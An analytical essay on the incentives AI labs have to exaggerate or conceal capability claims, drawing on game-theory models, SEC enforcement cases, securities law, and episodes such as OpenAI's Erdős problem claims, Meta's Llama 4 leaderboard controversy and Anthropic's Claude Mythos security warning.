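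So a claim can deceive part of the public and still inform a rival that knows how to discount it. The rival needs some knowledge of the audience, because the right discount is 0.2 if a quarter of listeners are credulous but 0.1 if half are. The formula also assumes that progress has no upper limit. If progress is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest labs again run out of higher claims to make.

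In a related version with only one listener, Kartik and colleagues note that it is enough for the sender to think the listener might be credulous, even if he is not. A lab that overestimates how gullible investors or rivals are may therefore exaggerate less than one that thinks everybody sees through its claims.

### What false AI claims have cost

For an AI company, k depends partly on how much work a lie takes. Nate, a shopping app that claimed to complete purchases with AI, allegedly needed hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center to keep up the pretense. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, put the app's actual automation rate at "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. A lab needs far fewer people to overstate a test score, so the legal penalty matters more.

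The main American enforcer is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. In March 2024, it settled its first cases of "AI washing", or false claims about using AI, against two investment advisers. The penalties totaled $400,000 (SEC, 2024). According to *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000.

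Individuals have sometimes faced heavier penalties than companies. In another 2024 settlement, a chief executive paid over $460,000 and accepted a five-year ban from the securities industry, while a board member paid $60,000, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024). The founder of Destiny Robotics, accused of misleading investors about a humanoid robot, paid just over $64,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Company Settles With SEC for Allegedly Misleading Investors* (2024). The former head of Kubient, which sold AI software for detecting advertising fraud, went to prison for a year and a day after fabricating results.

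The case closest to a capability claim involves Presto, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company told investors that the system eliminated human order taking and worked without intervention more than 95 percent of the time. But workers in the Philippines and India entered every order in the first version built on Presto's own technology, and one executive had warned colleagues that they were advertising the accuracy of an AI that was doing "NONE of the work". The 95 percent figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff.

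Presto raised about $59 million by selling shares while it was making these statements. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, because its finances were poor and it had taken steps to correct the problem (Cooley PubCo, 2025). A fine that is reduced when a company is short of money is a weak deterrent for a company that expects either to succeed or to go broke.

Prosecutors have been harsher toward Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 they charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first of its kind to head toward trial instead of a settlement, so it may show how far the law reaches.

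Newer cases have mostly concerned cruder fraud. On October 1, 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero) reported an SEC lawsuit alleging that a nonexistent AI trading platform took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. An April 2026 indictment accuses officers of a supposed AI automation company of misstating its finances, not its technology.

None of these cases tested a leading lab's account of how good its best model is. That could change, since David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, in an interview relayed by EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). But the overall chance of punishment does not seem to be rising. The SEC (2026) counted 348 enforcement actions on all subjects in the year to September, with $343 million in civil penalties, and the law firm WilmerHale's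 *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) described the totals as a continued decline.

A civil fine alone may do little to deter exaggeration. Suppose an exaggeration helps a company raise $10 million, regulators catch one such company in ten, and the fine is the $225,000 that Delphia paid. The expected fine is then $22,500. The risk of prison and private lawsuits raises the expected penalty considerably. Investors filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, fifteen in 2024 and sixteen in 2025, according to a count that Quinn Emanuel cites.

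### Boasts and forecasts

American courts generally dismiss lawsuits over *puffery*, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A company can usually call its product revolutionary or world-class without proving it. The SEC's case against Presto rested on checkable statements about who owned the technology, whether people entered the orders, and how often they had to step in.

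Puffery works much like the vague statements in Kartik's model. A claim with some true interpretation carries no lying cost, so "the AGI era" carries almost none. Greg Brockman protected himself further by saying he thought it "might" be about GPT‑6 Astra, since a speaker is rarely liable for an opinion he sincerely holds and has some basis for. The protection weakens if a company attaches a specific false fact to the boast.

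The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a *safe harbor* from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they label the statement as a forecast and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. "We expect our next model to automate most research" would probably qualify, but "our current model automates most research" would not, because it describes the present.

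The safe harbor does not bind the SEC, and it does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. It also excludes companies that do not file regular reports with the SEC, including most private AI labs. Those labs are still subject to the general ban on securities fraud, which Nate's founder was charged with violating.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

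Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 abruptly increased the legal risk of making some false claims. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over an important falsehood in the registration statement, the document describing the company to investors. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The statutory safe harbor did not cover forecasts in that document, though courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings.

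If a false claim in the registration statement caused the shares in Anthropic's $81 billion offering to lose a tenth of their value, buyers could in principle seek about $8 billion. That is more than twenty times all the civil penalties the SEC obtained in its 2026 fiscal year.

Everyday announcements also became riskier. A private lab has few investors, and they can often question its managers directly. Anyone can now trade Anthropic's shares, so a false blog post that moves the price could lead to a class action by thousands of people. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’* warns public companies to expect scrutiny of press releases, social media posts and earnings calls as well as formal filings. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in larger cases, so employees have a reason to report a lie.

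Forecasts outside the offering, however, became legally safer for Anthropic, which can now use the safe harbor for them. A rival should therefore trust Anthropic's statements about its existing models somewhat more than before the listing, but has no similar reason to trust its predictions more.

All these laws protect investors, and any benefit to rivals is incidental. A competitor that wasted a billion dollars pursuing a falsely announced breakthrough could not sue under them unless it had also traded the announcing company's shares. American law does let companies sue competitors over false advertising, but they have to show harm to their sales or reputation, and a misjudged research budget would probably not count.

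### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to AI developers whether or not they have investors to mislead. It forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

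The law matters for capability claims because a model's dangers depend on what it can do. A lab that falsely said its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon would be understating both the model's danger and its capability. But $1 million is a small sum for a company of this size. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and by Kaplan's account most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. The law may therefore not cover statements about those models' risks, however capable they are.

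### Which claims carry a price

| Claim by a lab | Legal price in the United States if untrue |
|---|---|
| "Our model completes 95 percent of these tasks without human help" | Substantial if investors rely on it, especially in a public offering |
| "We have entered a new era" | Almost none, because it is puffery |
| "Our next model will do the work of a research team" | Low for a listed company that adds warnings, higher in an initial public offering |
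| "We have made no such breakthrough" | Substantial if it misleads investors who then sell their shares |
| No statement at all | Usually none, unless the lab has a duty to disclose |
| "Our model poses no catastrophic risk" | Up to $1 million per violation for a large developer in California |

The fourth and fifth rows matter most for a lab that wants to seem weaker than it is. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a company that had denied being in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who had sold too cheaply could sue over the denial, but the court noted that silence is not misleading without a duty to speak. A lab can therefore usually hide its progress without liability by saying nothing, but it can't exaggerate its progress without making a statement.

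Making false numbers riskier to publish may also lead labs to exaggerate by choosing which numbers to report. A lab can report only the test on which its model excels, or spend weeks adjusting prompts before recording a score. Securities law forbids half-truths as well as lies, but an investor would have to show that the missing detail mattered. A foreign lab that sells no shares in the United States has little to fear from most of these rules, so a rival should discount its figures more heavily than the same figures from a company that has just sold stock to the American public.

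## Reputation: how repeated claims limit exaggeration

Securities law gives little help to a rival that acted on a false claim, but the rival can refuse to believe that lab's next claim. A lab that expects to make many more announcements therefore risks its credibility when it exaggerates, even if nobody will fine it. That risk depends on how likely the truth is to come out, how soon, and how much the lab will need to be believed afterward.

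### Friends and enemies

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who does not know whether the speaker is a friend, who wants the listener to judge correctly, or an enemy, who wants the listener to judge wrongly. The two meet repeatedly, some meetings matter more than others, and after each one the listener finds out whether the speaker told the truth. A friend always tells the truth, so a lie reveals that the speaker is an enemy, and the listener ignores the speaker from then on. An enemy may therefore tell the truth for a while so that the listener will believe a lie when more is at stake.

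A version with only two announcements shows how this works. Suppose each announcement is about whether one of Lab A's projects has succeeded, and success and failure are equally likely. Lab B responds to each announcement with a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is right if the project failed and 1 is right if it succeeded. B loses its squared error times the stakes, and if A is an enemy, A gains whatever B loses. B starts out thinking there is an 80 percent chance that A is a friend.

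The second announcement is the last, so an enemy has no reason to protect its reputation and lies. B allows for this by planning around 0.8 when A reports a success. If the project failed, B's squared error is 0.64. If B had already caught A lying, it would have ignored the report and planned around 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. An enemy therefore gains 0.39 times the second announcement's stakes by reaching it with its reputation intact.

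An enemy weighs what it could gain by lying the first time against what it could gain by being believed the second time. If the second stakes are 100, an enemy tells the truth when the first stakes are below 39 and always lies when they are above 125. Between those values it lies some of the time, for example half the time when the first stakes are 67.5.

A true statement improves A's reputation only if an enemy might have lied. When the first stakes are 20, B expects both friends and enemies to be honest, so an honest report leaves B's belief that A is a friend at 80 percent. When the first stakes are 67.5, an honest report raises that belief to 89 percent. So a lab's long record of accuracy on minor matters should not reassure a rival much, because an enemy would build up the same record before lying about something important.

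A lab that is honest on principle would behave like the friend in Sobel's model, though few labs are friends of their competitors in the ordinary sense. A lab might also behave this way if it needs rivals to understand it correctly, perhaps because it hopes to negotiate a joint slowdown.

### When honest mistakes hide lies

In Sobel's model, one lie is enough to ruin an enemy's credibility, because the speaker always knows the truth. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to speakers whose own information is imperfect, such as company insiders and financial gurus. A false statement may then be an honest mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

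Credibility can fall slowly. Suppose B again starts out 80 percent confident that A is honest. An opportunist has the same information as an honest lab but reports the opposite of what it believes half the time, so half of its claims turn out false. The table shows B's confidence after a run of false claims.

| How often an honest lab is right | After one false claim | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
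| Always | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 percent of the time | 44% | 14% | 3% |
| 60 percent of the time | 76% | 72% | 67% |

A lab should rarely be wrong about what its current model scored on a test, so one or two false reports ought to destroy its credibility. Honest forecasts are wrong more often, so a failed forecast is weaker evidence of dishonesty. A lab could predict three times that its next model will automate some kind of work, be wrong each time, and still look more likely to be honest than not. The law already makes forecasts less risky to exaggerate than statements about the present, and reputation does little to correct this.

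### Keeping one's word

Some announcements are promises, such as a release date or a commitment to let outsiders test a model. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a firm that tells each of a series of customers what it is about to do. Customers can see whether the firm kept its word in the past. An honest firm chooses its promises but always keeps them, while an opportunistic one may break them.

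In their example, a firm that delivers high quality to a trusting customer earns 1 when its costs are normal and loses 1 when they are high. If costs are normal 70 percent of the time, a firm that maintains a reputation for always delivering high quality earns 0.4 on average. A firm with a reputation for honesty can warn customers when costs are high. It gives up those sales but avoids losing money on them, so it earns 0.7 on average. A lab could similarly protect its reputation by announcing that a model will be late instead of rushing it out.

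But such a reputation may never get started. If customers suspect that only an opportunist would promise high quality, an honest firm may avoid making the promise, so customers never see it kept. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a patient firm avoids this problem if customers think it occasionally has no choice about quality. An honest firm must then sometimes make each possible promise, so no promise can count too heavily against it, and customers who keep seeing the firm honor its word can doubt it only a limited number of times. The result also extends to a firm that observes its product's quality and describes it before customers decide, which is closer to a capability claim.

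A rival, B, may never learn whether lab A's past claims were true. It might know only that A announced a breakthrough in about half of the past ten years, which fits both a lab that announces only real breakthroughs and one that decides by coin toss. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) shows that a patient speaker can earn trust even then, if bold claims are relatively more attractive to it when they are true. A small cost of lying can be enough. If A is going to announce a breakthrough in half of all years anyway, it will prefer to do so in the years when it has one. B can then infer honesty from the frequency of A's claims, provided B thought from the start that A might be the kind of lab that sticks to an honest rule.

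When listeners have only coarse information about a speaker's past, reputation may make trust possible without guaranteeing it. As Luo and Wolitzky describe Best and Quigley (2024), such a speaker can do as well as if it had committed in advance to a rule about what to say, but this is only one of many equilibria. A lab in this position can't be sure that years of honesty will lead people to believe its claims.

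### When exposure deters exaggeration

A simple condition brings these considerations together. Suppose that exaggerating today gains A an amount G. With probability p, B discovers the exaggeration d periods later, and from then on A loses L in every period because B no longer believes it. A values one unit next period at δ units today, where δ, the *discount factor*, is less than 1. The expected loss is p(δ^d·L + δ^(d+1)·L + …), which adds up to the right-hand side of the condition. Exaggeration does not pay if

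G ≤ p·δ^d·L/(1 − δ)

Suppose the gain from exaggerating, G, is 10, with p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and L = 3. If exposure comes after one period, A's expected loss is 13.5, which is more than the gain, so A does better to be honest. If exposure comes after six periods, the expected loss is 8.0, which is less than the gain, so A exaggerates. With these values, A is honest if exposure takes three periods or fewer and exaggerates if it takes four or more.

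| Change from the case with a one-period delay | A's expected loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 13.5 |
| Exposure takes six periods | 8.0 |
| The chance of exposure falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Each period, there is a one in ten chance that the race ends | 6.4 |
| B starts believing A again four periods after the exposure | 4.6 |

Ambiguous terms make an exaggeration less likely to be exposed. If "solved" can mean either that a model proved a theorem or that it found somebody else's proof, a lab can say it intended the weaker meaning when challenged.

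A lab that expects the race to end soon has less use for its credibility later. In the table, the one in ten chance that the race ends lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81, which more than halves the expected loss. Staff turnover has the same effect on an individual. An executive with a one in ten chance of leaving each period may care about today's publicity as much as the company does, but will bear less of the later damage to the company's reputation.

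The last row matters because permanent disbelief is hard to sustain. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, point out that ignoring an informed speaker also hurts the listener. In the model with one lab (A) and one rival (B), where A's bias is 0.05, A would gain only 0.0025 from one exaggeration if B always believed it. If B then ignored A, both would lose 0.083 in each later period. That threat would easily deter A if A believed B would carry it out, but both would prefer to start again, and a lab that expects this has less to fear. With the numbers in the table, B would have to stay skeptical for at least 13 periods to deter the exaggeration.

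Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that once the two sides can renegotiate, B cannot get anything close to the full benefit of honest reports. In this model, the efficient arrangements that survive renegotiation are compromises. For example, A might truthfully report 0.60 and B might plan around 0.62, partway toward the 0.65 that A wants. Or A might inflate its report and B might act as if it believed A, despite knowing the report was inflated. A government might humor a useful adviser in this way. A competing lab seems less likely to do so deliberately, though it may well start listening to A again.

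States face a similar calculation when they threaten each other. The political scientist Anne Sartori argued in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that a state caught bluffing will find it harder to persuade opponents in its next dispute. A state may therefore concede a minor issue rather than bluff, to keep its credibility for a more important one. This incentive, like a lab's, depends on opponents discovering the bluff and on the state caring about future disputes.

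### Ten Erdős problems

Two OpenAI announcements, made seven months apart, allow a rough test of these ideas. Both concerned problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left behind hundreds of them. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

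Fortune (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. The word "found" was also ambiguous, since it can mean proving a result or locating it in the literature. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had used the phrase "found solutions" while knowing what GPT-5 had contributed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts.

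The deterrence condition does not explain this exaggeration well. The claim was about a public list with an attentive owner, so a calculating lab should have expected that it would likely be exposed, as it was within days. Carelessness seems a better explanation, particularly since Sellke's accurate statement became false when Weil passed it on. The condition covers exaggerations that a lab weighs up in advance. It does not cover an excited executive who has not checked the facts, except that a lab with a lot to lose might check its executives' posts.

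Some observers lowered their estimate of OpenAI's progress as well as its honesty. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as the latest sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was becoming less clear. But strong labs can exaggerate too, and a rival that concluded from the blunder that OpenAI was far from doing original mathematics would have been wrong by the following May.

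### The unit distance proof

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed the largest possible number grew only very slightly faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements in which this number grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than 1.

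This time OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the company's researchers had given the model the problem about two weeks earlier. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Lijie Chen had used the model and that Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the result. Sellke and Sawhney then asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to check it.

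OpenAI released the proof with an abridged record of the model's reasoning and a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In it, the mathematicians gave their own shorter proof and commented individually on the result. Bloom, who had exposed the October claim, wrote that the AI's original proof was "completely valid". By July, other mathematicians were building on the result, as the references in *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) show.

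So OpenAI supplied far more proof in May than in October. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* reported that the May announcement also met heavier scrutiny because of the October one. By then the magazine described Weil, who had made the false claim, as a former OpenAI executive, so he was no longer at the company to face that scrutiny.

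It is less clear whether the events of October caused the change. OpenAI might have recruited referees anyway, because a new proof of a famous result needs them more than a list of references does. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September went further by including a version that a computer could check.

There is some evidence that an expert still took OpenAI's word seriously. W. T. Gowers, one of the nine, first heard of the result from Bubeck on a video call and mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture rather than found a counterexample. A proof would have been more alarming, because Gowers expected it to require a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers spent the evening considering whether AI might soon make mathematicians redundant, apparently without having seen a proof. This is only one case,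 and Bubeck's personal standing may have mattered more than OpenAI's.

Readers can also check a proof without trusting its source, so the acceptance of the result does not show that OpenAI had recovered its reputation. Reputation matters for the claims that outsiders could not check. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose and that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the proof in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex. But Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the model's original output.

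A rival would also want to know how often the model fails. OpenAI had tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI (2026) published success rates for the unit distance problem at different amounts of computing power, but a rival would need the results for the whole collection to judge whether the model is reliable or was lucky. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that people can draw the wrong conclusions from a success if they do not see every time an AI wrongly claimed to have a proof.

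Errors are exposed only if somebody is willing to check for them. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, noted that the final argument took only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to verify a longer one. An error in a 300-page proof of an obscure theorem might go unnoticed for years, and by then the lab that published it may have little left to lose.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

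Meta's case shows what happens over a longer period after exposure. On April 5, 2025, the company released its Llama 4 models. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), it called one of them, Maverick, the best multimodal model in its class. An experimental version of Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labeled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they could download. They soon noticed that the public version lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style that had done well with voters.

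In an April 8 statement that Willison also reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to test the public version. It also changed its rules, which should make the same trick easier to catch.

Submitting many models can also inflate a score, even if every model is labeled correctly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the site's main leaderboard and 16 more on its vision leaderboard. Suppose 27 models are equally good and each one's measured score is typically off by 10 points at random. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A lab that publishes only that score misleads its audience, even though the result is real.

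Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said in an interview that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, he added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's whole generative AI organization. The people responsible therefore lost standing at Meta, which should discourage their successors from doing the same. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit.

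That unit's first model, Muse Spark, appeared a year after Llama 4. The change in leadership had not restored Meta's reputation, at least with one journalist. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reminded readers of the earlier manipulation and treated the new scores as provisional until independent experts had tested them.

Meta did supply independent evidence by giving early access to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Muse Spark scored 52 on the company's index, compared with 18 for Maverick (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Meta reported 42.8 percent without tools and Artificial Analysis measured 39.9, according to VentureBeat. Small differences in how testers run a benchmark can produce such a gap, so it does not show that Meta was exaggerating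 again. Google's published figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a vision test was also 1.5 points higher than the independent one.

Meta also admitted that the model was weaker at coding and at long tasks it had to carry out on its own. Such an admission is believable from any lab that wants to be overrated, even one with a poor record. Artificial Analysis also found in its own tests that the model's performance on such tasks did not stand out.

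Outsiders had a good independent test of Muse Spark, but they had fewer chances than with Llama 4 to find problems that testing had missed. Anyone could download Llama 4, which is how users had noticed the difference between the two versions, while Muse Spark was at first available only in Meta's own products and to selected partners. It is also unclear whether Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access because of the Llama 4 affair or would have done so anyway.

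### When listeners discount everyone

A lab's credibility also depends on how other labs behave. On June 2, 2026, a working group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The group wrote that technology companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, and complained that companies announce results on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them. It advised policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

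The group had been working on the declaration for eight months, so it was not a response to the unit distance result, and it did not single out any company. If policymakers take its advice and discount every lab's announcements equally, an honest lab suffers as much as one that exaggerates. Each lab then has less credibility to lose, so L falls and exaggeration becomes more tempting. The honest lab's best response may be to rely less on its word and publish more proof.

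The working group also objected to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure their products' general reasoning. In its May announcement, OpenAI had argued that a model able to keep a complicated argument coherent would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, but the outside mathematicians could vouch only for the geometry.

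## Danger warnings as indirect claims of progress

A lab can also announce its progress indirectly, by declaring a model too dangerous to release. Listeners learn that the model may be dangerous and that the lab has managed to build it. A rival that would discount a boast may take the warning more seriously, because a company seems to have little to gain from calling its own product dangerous.

OpenAI provided an early example in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November. chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Harms Race Podcast*, traces the industry's habit of presenting capabilities as dangers to that announcement. On this account, the habit does not require bad faith, because a company can voice concern without losing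 anything, while acting on it puts the company at a disadvantage. A warning alone is cheap talk, but a lab can also attach proof to it or give something up because of it, and Anthropic did some of both in April 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious and previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company published details of several that programmers had already fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

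Anthropic withheld the details of many unfixed flaws and instead published a *cryptographic hash* of each description, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but anyone who sees the text later can confirm that it matches. Anthropic therefore could not revise its descriptions afterward without detection, but until it revealed the descriptions, outsiders could not tell whether the flaws were real.

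It also withheld the model from the general public and gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Defense One (2026) reported that the program later grew to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

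Rivals could learn about Anthropic's general progress from these warnings because the model's hacking skill was a by-product. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the skill came from general improvements, not special training in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributed it to the model's coding and reasoning. A rival could infer that Anthropic was ahead in those areas too, and that the rival's own next model might be just as dangerous.

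Rivals had evidence beyond inference, because Anthropic published test scores and, as *How scary is Claude Mythos* recounts, hundreds of pages of documentation. The model did so well on existing tests of offensive hacking that its scores gave only a lower bound on its ability. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was also a launch partner and could presumably try the model for itself, but OpenAI was not listed as one.

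### Did the lost sales make the warning costly?

On April 21, Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people you built a bomb and adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in a few hands. Both charges concern Anthropic's motives, and both could be true even if the model was as capable as Anthropic claimed.

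Anthropic's defenders can point to what it gave up. It withheld from general sale a model that beat its best product, at a time when the leading labs were rarely more than a few months apart. It also promised participants free usage worth $100 million and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's explanation that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

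Skeptics can reply that the sacrifice was small. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud service offered the model to approved customers from the first day. Once participants had used up their credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic released models of the same class to the public on June 9, only nine weeks after the warning, with the riskiest requests going to an older model. The publicity also had some value to a company preparing to sell shares.

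Even a large sacrifice would have been poor evidence of strength, because it fails the separating condition. Suppose nine weeks of sales are worth 6 units to a strong lab and 2 to a weak lab, whose model fewer people would buy, and being seen as strong is worth 5 to either. If withholding a model convinced people that a lab was strong, a strong lab would lose 1 unit by doing it and a weak lab would gain 3, so only the weak lab would have a reason to declare its model too dangerous to sell.

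The lost sales are better evidence that Anthropic believed its warning than that the model was capable, since a lab that thought its model harmless would have had less reason to give them up. A rival judging the model's ability should look at the software flaws it found. Programmers at other organizations had already fixed some of them, Anthropic had promised to reveal many more once they were fixed, and many partners had been using the model for weeks. A lab with a weak model could have hired experts to find one old flaw in OpenBSD, but it could hardly have found thousands across every major system that way.

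Altman's own company, OpenAI, later said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time.

### A proven hazard and an inferred lead

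Ding's model is based on the Mythos announcement but leaves out the test scores and documentation, to see what a rival would infer from the warning alone. In the model, Lab A may find proof that its system has a dangerous capability. The lab can publish the proof or stay silent, but it can't fake proof. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by fixing software. Lab B also hears the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning proves that the hazard exists, but Lab B has to infer how advanced Lab A is.

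B can infer from a warning that A is more likely to be advanced, because advanced labs find hazards more often. In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the labs that find proof of a hazard are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those that don't. If A is advanced, speeding up is worth 10 units to B, because B can still catch up and take some of the market. Otherwise it is worth nothing. B must subtract 3 units from this ordinarily, or 6 once it knows that the hazard is real, because speeding up has become riskier for B too. After a warning, B therefore expects to gain from speeding up only if it thinks A is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced.

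That gives Ding's condition for pursuit. Let q be the share of advanced labs among all those that have found a hazard, and u the belief at which B breaks even. Warnings provoke pursuit if

q > u

Here q is 0.7 and u is 0.6, so they do. If the confirmed hazard raised B's cost to 8 instead of 6, u would be 0.8, and B would keep its planned pace after every warning.

But A chooses whether to report a hazard, so the labs B hears from are not a random sample of those that have found one. A's return from reporting, R, includes the value to A of a lower accident risk and any outside reward. Issuing a warning also has an expense, such as the work of verifying the finding, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 units. A warning leads B to speed up with probability x. If B speeds up, an advanced A loses 3 units and a less advanced A loses 1, because an advanced lab has a more valuable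 lead to protect. An advanced lab therefore reports when its expense is below R − 3x, and a less advanced lab reports when its expense is below R − x.

Suppose R is 4. If B never pursued, a third of the advanced labs and a third of the others would report, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and B would do better to pursue. If B always pursued, only 8 percent of advanced labs would report, compared with 25 percent of the others. Advanced labs would then send only 44 percent of warnings, and B would do better to keep its pace. In equilibrium, B pursues after 61 percent of warnings. At that rate, 18 percent of advanced labs and 28 percent of the others report, exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced labs, and B does equally well whether or not it pursues.

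An advanced lab and a less advanced one can therefore have the same proof and behave differently. If each would lose 3 units by reporting, the less advanced lab would warn publicly and the advanced lab would say nothing. B should believe all of the warning's claims about the hazard, but think A somewhat less likely to be advanced than if an inspector had found the same proof.

All this assumes that B can still catch up. Otherwise, advanced labs would have more reason to speak, because news of their lead would discourage B.

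### Why a reward for warnings speeds up the race

Suppose a government wants more warnings and pays labs 1 unit for each, which raises R from 4 to 5. If B kept pursuing after 61 percent of warnings, more labs of both kinds would report, but the number of advanced labs reporting would grow proportionally more because fewer of them reported before. Their share of warnings would rise from 60 to 63 percent. Pursuit would then be profitable, so B would pursue more often. Some advanced labs would stop reporting as a result, until their share returned to 60 percent, which happens when B pursues after 76 percent of warnings.

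| | R = 4 | R = 5 | R = 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn publicly | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| Advanced labs that report confidentially | – | – | 10% |
| Other labs that warn publicly | 28% | 35% | 33% |
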